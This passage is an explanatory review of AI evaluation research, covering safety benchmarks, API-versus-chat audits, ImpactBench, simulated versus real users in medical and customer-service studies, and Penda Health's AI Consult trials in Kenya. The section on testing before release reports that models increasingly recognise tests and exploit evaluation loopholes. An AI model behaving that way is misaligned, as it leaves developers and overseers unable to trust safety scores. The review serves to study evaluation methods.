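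The benchmarks agreed much more on which models were the most and least safe than on how to rank those in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. In contrast, a finance model's rank ranged over nine of the 13 positions, and the rank of Meditron3, a medical model, ranged over six. A hospital choosing between specialised models could easily get a different ranking by using another benchmark.

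Benchmarks also agreed more on some types of harm than on others. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud, 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings on other harms, so the choice of benchmark affected the rankings more than the type of harm did. Fraud is fairly concrete, whereas people can reasonably disagree about when an explanation of surveillance becomes help with spying. The exposure estimate for hate might therefore be quite different if it used refusal rates from another benchmark.

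### The tested model and the product people use

Evaluators usually test a commercial model through its API, which lets software send prompts directly. Most people use a chat page, where the company may add its own instructions and moderation. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users. The researchers took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. They asked each question through each interface three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 answers.

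| Web search | BBQ, API | BBQ, chat page | SafetyBench, API | SafetyBench, chat page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| On | 77.8% | 75.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in every case, and on SafetyBench it changed which of the two interfaces scored higher. A company that tested the API without search could report 88.5% for a product that scores 84.4% when people use it with search.

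These gaps are modest, and the ones on BBQ could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement between the interfaces came from the model's randomness. Without search, two attempts at the same BBQ question gave different answers 10% of the time when both went through the chat page, and 13% of the time when one went through each interface. But this randomness is itself a problem, because evaluators commonly run each question only once.

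The accuracy scores didn't capture larger differences in what users would see. When the model searched the web, only about 4% of the pages it cited for a question appeared through both the API and the chat page. Without search, 39% of the API's answers on SafetyBench contained only the chosen option, while the chat page almost always added an explanation. The benchmark doesn't score that explanation, although a user might rely on it.

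The model declined to answer only six times, on four questions about age, religion or race, and never on all three attempts in the same setting. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. Inconsistent refusals would be a serious fault in a system asked for dangerous information, but these questions had harmless correct answers, so six refusals are weak evidence about real safeguards. The audit also covers only one model and single questions from users who weren't logged in. Products that store information about their users could differ more from the API.

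### What benchmark developers use themselves

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants evaluated their companies' products with internal tests, not published benchmarks. These tests draw on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

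Participants often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but didn't know whether any developer had adopted it. Another doubted that scores did much more than let a company say its product was okay. He was the only participant who regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would soon learn any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset.

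The developers also disagreed about what to do when human raters disagree. One had organised repeated training sessions and rounds of annotation to help mental health experts agree on which replies were harmful. Another thought a benchmark should preserve these disagreements, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes.

The interviews covered five volunteers recruited through the researchers' professional networks and social media, so they can't show how common these practices are. But they suggest why 89% of the benchmarks in Yu's review use fixed data. Updates take time and money, and a developer who hears nothing from users has little reason to spend either.

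Companies can update their internal tests as a product changes, but outsiders rarely get to examine them. Li and colleagues therefore want companies to describe their testing methods publicly, and suggest that bodies such as NIST collect feedback for benchmark developers.

### ImpactBench and its simulated users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these weaknesses but still relies on simulation. It covers whole conversations and tests for effects that a refusal rate would miss, such as a chatbot encouraging dependence or doing a student's thinking for them. Among these studies, it is the strongest attempt to evaluate effects on people without real users.

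The team turned criteria from 26 benchmarks, some of which outside experts had submitted, into 809 behaviours that a judge can mark as present or absent. Of these, 460 are helpful and 349 harmful. For each behaviour, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns, following a plan to push the chatbot towards a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna read each conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Running all six versions for each behaviour on ten chatbots produced 48,540 conversations.

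In one simulated conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help weighing a stable job against an offer in another city. The model first suggested a way to compare them, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user objected, it admitted it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. A benchmark that scored only the first or last reply would have missed the failure.

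On average, the chatbots showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. Their worst results were on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviours, such as doing the student's work, only 16.3% of the time. The models also differed more in avoiding harmful behaviours than in showing helpful ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoided harmful behaviours in 29.8% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 68.4%, while rates for helpful behaviours ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%.

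These percentages don't estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Internal reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of a sample of conversations, and many real users would have accepted the first answer.

The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases. This figure appears to be based on only 36 conversations, since no others had ratings from several experts. Those conversations covered four of the 809 behaviours and came from an earlier set of models. The experts could choose pass, borderline or fail, and pairs of them made the same choice between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the behaviour. They agreed least on whether a chatbot had guided a learner's reasoning. The judge may agree with the experts about as often as their own disagreements allow, but a majority verdict is a weak standard when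 experts disagree this often.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the scores. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten chatbots tested, and it and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra took the top two places for both helpful and harmful behaviours. Those rankings may have been deserved, but a second judge from another company would be a useful check. Every chatbot also failed every conversation on a group of seven harmful behaviours that interfere with a user's planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the criteria and judgments before attributing that result to the models.

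A public website presents the results as a label like those on food. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna receives a B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, although their overall scores are 0.71 and 0.69. The label is easier to understand than a research paper, but a parent could read too much into the difference between the grades.

ImpactBench records what chatbots do, so their effect on users has to be inferred. A chatbot that encourages independence could still have dependent users, and a six-turn conversation can't show a habit forming over months. Internal reviewers rated 81% of sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but a conversation can look realistic without matching what real users would do. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that simulation needs to be paired with evidence from real users.

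### Testing before release

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the chatbots recognised the conversations as tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until people are using the system.

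A higher safety score could therefore mean that a model has become safer or that it has become better at detecting tests. A score could also understate a model's safety, because the model might misbehave in a test as a result of detecting it. More realistic prompts may reduce the problem, but evaluators would still have to compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use.

Developers still have strong reasons to run safety benchmarks before release. A simulation can find some faults before anyone is hurt, whereas Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that research on the effects of chatbots mostly describes harms and benefits after they have occurred. Benchmarks also cost less than studies of real users, and developers can repeat the same test whenever the model changes. It would be difficult to recruit people for 48,540 conversations, and hard to justify exposing a suicidal teenager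 to an untested chatbot.

Benchmark results are more convincing when a model fails than when it passes. A model may pass because the judge was lenient, the prompts were familiar or it recognised the test. The judge can also record a failure by mistake, but a developer can check this by reading the conversation. The developers of GPT-5.6 Terra can see where it told the user to turn down a job and try to fix the fault, even if few real users would have pressed it that far.

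## Medical chatbots with simulated and real users

ImpactBench and many other tests of chatbots use a language model to play the user, because recruiting people is slow. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues considered simulated people too unreliable to support responsible decisions about AI. Researchers can check whether that is still true by giving real and simulated users the same task and comparing the results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms.

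*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A chatbot's mistake can therefore keep someone from seeing a clinician who might have corrected it.

### How the study worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists.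 Each scenario also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, because real patients have to work out which facts matter.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that had led them to it. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

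People who choose to consult a chatbot may differ from those who prefer a search engine, for example in age or education. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the tools. The control group also shows how well people manage without a chatbot, which a benchmark score cannot measure.

### Results with and without people

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

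| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

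On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the models named relevant conditions much less often than the models alone did, and less often than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Odds compare successes with failures, so this doesn't mean 1.76 times as many correct answers. For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, the control group would have about 47% correct. The control group was also more likely to name the conditions that the doctors had marked as serious.

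The chatbots made no significant difference to how often people chose the right action. Across all four groups, people chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That explanation fits the results for identifying conditions better than the results for choosing what to do. Even when the models worked alone and had every fact, they recommended the wrong action in 44% of cases, so perfect communication would not have made them safe to rely on for deciding whether someone needs an ambulance. For a patient with a dangerous headache, that decision is probably more urgent than naming the illness.

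The scoring may also exaggerate the drop in identifying conditions. The task was to name all relevant conditions, and wrong ones carried no penalty. Participants named only 1.33 on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to match the doctors' list. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, because people wrote the answers in both groups.

### What users left out and what they ignored

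Information was lost at two points. When users described the symptoms in their own words, the share of cases in which the models named a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points on average. The share in which users then named a relevant condition in their answers was at least another 34 points lower. With Command R+, more than half of the users who had received a relevant suggestion named no relevant condition.

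To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's possible responses.

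The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That figure seems to come from the 16 incomplete first messages, which are a small sample and weren't all mistakes. It also leaves out the larger loss at the second point, for which the models are partly responsible. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

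The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model told a British user to call part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Users could sometimes correct such errors, as when a participant steered Llama 3 back to the right conclusion after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone.

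In the best-known example, two people were given the scenario about bleeding around the brain. Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. One received advice to go to an emergency department immediately. The other received advice to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider a painkiller, which could have been fatal for a real patient.

The messages differed in substance as well as wording, although press reports presented this as a case of tiny changes in wording. Bean and colleagues note that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly, a fact included in the scenario. A doctor who heard about the other symptoms could have asked how the headache began, but GPT-4o gave its reassuring advice without asking. Bean told *The New York Times* that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, so that patients don't have to write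 the perfect message.

After the experiment, participants in the GPT-4o group were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been no better at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. As in Mehandru's experiment with physicians, a satisfaction survey would have been misleading.

### Exam questions as a predictor

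Developers commonly test models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. To find out whether MedQA scores predict how well people do with a chatbot, the researchers selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

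The models usually scored above 60% on the exam questions, which is the approximate pass mark for people. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing an action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores also had little correlation with the users' results, so they could not be used to predict which scenarios would cause trouble.

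The correlation is weak partly because there were few questions. Only six matched the tinnitus scenario, so one more correct answer would raise a model's score on them by 17 percentage points. That noise can't explain why the exam scores were so much higher overall. An exam question supplies the important facts and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a chatbot often has to get the facts from someone who doesn't know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap" and argues that evaluators should test it separately.

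### Simulated patients as a predictor

The researchers then repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, add no new symptoms and consult one of the three chatbots before answering the two questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, 300 in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. They did better than real people on both, though in naming conditions they were closer to the human results than the models alone had been. They also varied far less than real people given the same scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

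A simulation with inflated scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating human scores to simulated scores across the ten scenarios. For the choice of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, so a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a rise of only two or three points in the human score. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so higher simulated scores did not go with higher human scores.

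With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise. The slope for conditions with Command R+ has a margin of error of 0.51, so a moderate relationship is possible, but none of the margins comes close to including 1. The experiment also tested only one simulated patient, with one set of instructions. A better simulator might do better, and two studies of customer service give some idea of how hard that is.

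### Simulated customers in four countries

Both studies used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an online shop or an airline. The agent can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. A language model normally plays the customer.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to take the customer's place. They first ran the benchmark five times with simulated customers, then chose 18 shopping tasks, three for each possible number of successes from none to five. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. To measure how far the simulated results were from the human ones, they adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

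$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \, |h_i - s_i|$$

Here h is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, s is its success rate with simulated customers, and w is the share of the human conversations at that level. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The differences at these two levels are 30.8 and 21.0 points, an average of 25.9. Over all six levels, the error was 15.1 points.

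Comparing only the overall averages would have hidden most of this. The simulated average was 50% by design, and the agent's average with Americans was 45.2%, because underestimates on some tasks offset overestimates on others. An evaluator therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, since the agent would probably do a little better on a task it had failed five times in a row if the researchers ran the simulation again.

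The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than for others. The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34. The American groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
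| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. A single simulated customer produces one success rate, which hides this gap much as the pharmacy's average error rate hid the faulty Somali labels. A company that relied on that rate could launch a service that works noticeably worse for some customers.

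The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the human ones. Real customers were more often the cause, because they misunderstood their task or completed only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy and miss that it needed to handle confusion better.

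### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on all 165 of a benchmark's shopping and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

Differences in the conversations may explain why. Very short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%. Simulators also tended to give a full name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When things went wrong, people complained, while simulators more often changed their approach without protest. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

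They summarised the resemblance in a score from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four compare behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates and one compares the ratings that customers gave it afterwards. For each feature of behaviour, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. GPT-4o's politeness would score 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with one another in the same way, the overall score was 92.7. The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and four models that developers had trained specifically for this kind of role scored lower than most of the others.

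Simulated customers were also unreliable judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check also disagreed with the human customers, who rated 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures as successful, and a third of those it marked as successes as failed or only partly successful. Customers can misjudge whether an order went through, and later audits found faults in the benchmark, so either verdict could be wrong.

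Better instructions for the simulator may help, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the calibration error for some groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions based on their findings, some features became more human, but the overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Both groups would keep using simulation. Zhou and colleagues recommend it for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. They suggest then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues advise using several models as simulated users, because changing only that model moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also want evaluators to check the results with people from different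 backgrounds. Combining simulated and human testing in this way seems sensible for an online shop, where a failed return is usually an annoyance. Medical advice would need enough human testers to reveal rare but serious mistakes.

### Newer models

By the time Bean's study appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had phased out the version of GPT-4o it tested. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that newer models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could address one of the main problems, since asking how the headache began might have led GPT-4o to the right advice. But the company's figures describe the models' behavior and give little evidence of whether users now pick the right suggestion from the reply. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open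 whether people will get better results from them.

*CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health, a more recent OpenAI tool for consumers, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the tool was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users, or the friends and relatives they mentioned, played down the symptoms. These results come from written cases, so they too leave out what real users would have asked and done. Still, they suggest that the models' trouble with choosing an action continued after GPT-4o.

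In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. The trial shows that people can benefit from these models, but the result can't be assumed to hold for the public. Students in about their fourth year of medical training are better placed than most patients to recognise an important symptom and reject a poor suggestion.

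Two trials with members of the public could add to this evidence. One at Lahore University of Management Sciences is designed to fix the failures that Bean's team observed. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, it will compare ordinary GPT-4o with a version that first asks about the patient's history, then lists possible conditions with their likelihood and a recommended action. Because both groups use the same model, a difference between them would show the effect of the questions and the layout. The trial began recruiting its 220 participants in July 2026 and should finish a year later. The other trial, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, compared AI assistance with ordinary internet searches. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*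 lists it as completed in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, nearly five times as many as in the British study.

It will always be hard for user studies to keep up with new models, but the testing needn't take long. Bean's team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time would add a good deal to that, but a large developer could easily afford such a study before a release. Most of the delay came afterwards, as the journal published the paper nine months after receiving it in May 2025.

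In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Mahdi compares testing chatbots with real users to the clinical trials that regulators require for new medicines. The comparison is a fair argument for testing with people before release, but it is less helpful afterward, because a medicine keeps the same formula after its trial, whereas a company can change a chatbot every few weeks. Regulators would have to decide which changes require a new study.

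### Acting out an illness

Bean's participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for AI evaluation at Stanford University, told *The New York Times* that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A real patient can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain is worse after a meal, and has more reason to persist than a participant paid £2.25. But the participants had a clear written description of their symptoms and weren't frightened or in pain. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

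This objection applies less to the comparison with the control group, because those participants were acting too. The result may still depend on the setting, since British participants could use a free and reliable health service website and the conditions were mostly familiar. A chatbot might do better by comparison in a country without such a website, or for a rare disease that is hard to find with a search engine.

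Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests only once models do well in the written ones. Google has since tried a chatbot with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging because many of Bean's participants left out important facts when giving their history.

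Ninety-eight patients are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of conversations were bad enough to stop, a study of this size would still have about a 5% chance of including none. The study took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. A randomised trial with real patients could compare the chatbot's histories with those that nurses or doctors take, and record what happened to the patients afterwards, as researchers did with a clinical assistant in Kenya.

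## A clinical assistant tested on patients in Kenya

AI Consult is a clinical assistant belonging to Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. It advises clinicians, unlike the chatbots in Bean's study, which answered members of the public directly. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

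Researchers have graded the tool's advice and the clinicians' records, and have followed up patients. The benefits were harder to find the more directly the researchers measured patients' health.

### How AI Consult works

In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice from a language model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. When officers rated a reply, they gave it a thumbs up 99.5% of the time. In interviews, though, some complained that the model recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Officers who felt sure of a diagnosis, rightly or wrongly, often didn't click the button.

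The version in the later studies runs in the background. When an officer fills in a key part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name. It adds instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of good alerts. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer does not have to change anything.

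OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which an officer had diagnosed tonsillitis, but the patient's blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia and suggested looking for the cause, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The model works only from what the officer types, so it couldn't have responded to a symptom the officer missed or left out.

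Penda changed the tool's design several times after watching clinicians use it. An early version checked the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green signal because officers otherwise waited in case an alert was coming. When many officers used the tool at once, replies became too slow to be useful, a fault that testing before release had not revealed.

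### Grading the advice

Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 replies from the first version and found none unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had an outside panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024. Nearly all the replies agreed with local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's 100 cases would have been less than 1 in 1,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

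The harmful recommendation appeared at least partly in the final record in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), while the tool's advice reduced only 22% of the risks that the panel found in officers' original notes. A later check of the most serious cases found that the model's advice had often agreed with a mistake already in the notes. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, so the difference does not necessarily mean that officers preferred bad advice to good. Penda's follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

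### Fewer errors in the records

Tests on written cases gave reason to expect a large benefit from such tools. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by nurses. Family physicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated the models higher in nine of 11 areas. For accuracy, the doctors averaged 2.76 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.73. But the models answered alone, from a complete description, and GPT-4o wasn't among them.

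Penda and OpenAI studied AI Consult in Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period. Its error rates are approximate and were worked out from the published reductions.

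| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

All four reductions were statistically significant. With the tool, about one fewer visit in every 18 had a diagnostic error. The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult, so either care at Penda needed much improvement or the physicians were strict raters.

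The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it probably doesn't explain the reductions.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the record. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. If an officer listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, the raters could count that as an error. A reminder to write it down would remove the error without changing the child's care. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the records, the measured benefits were even larger. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. The researchers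 suggest this could reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, because a language model had also been checking the officers' notes.

Reviewers of records also can't find an illness that the officer never noticed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) instead used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool in two Nigerian clinics. This is slower and more expensive than rating records, but the evidence about the patient doesn't depend on the officer's notes.

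Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of these, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Of those who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic and been satisfied when they got one.

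### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

At first, officers often dismissed the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's final response on some part of the record was still red. For comparison, the software also ran silently for the clinicians without access. Early in the study, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so showing the alerts had made little difference.

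In March 2025 Penda began a campaign to change this. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers told officers how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers' and praised those who did well. They also asked officers to type during the visit, because some had been completing the record after the patient had collected the medicines. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The officers who left the most visits in red didn't improve.

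The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% in the main period. Korom and colleagues credit the campaign for the larger reduction, but Penda had also made the software faster and improved its instructions, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap. The campaign probably helped, though the study can't separate its effect from the effect of the software changes.

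A target like this could encourage officers to aim for a better signal instead of helping the patient. There is some evidence that the colours reflected the quality of treatment. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment signal was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green signal did not guarantee correct treatment. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors.

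Two deaths show why it matters whether clinicians act on alerts. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool, though the software, running silently, had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs. An infant died after a visit in which AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

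### The randomised trial

OpenAI funded the 2025 study and helped analyse it, and the study included little information about patients' health. A mostly different team addressed both weaknesses in a trial sponsored by PATH, a global health nonprofit, and funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

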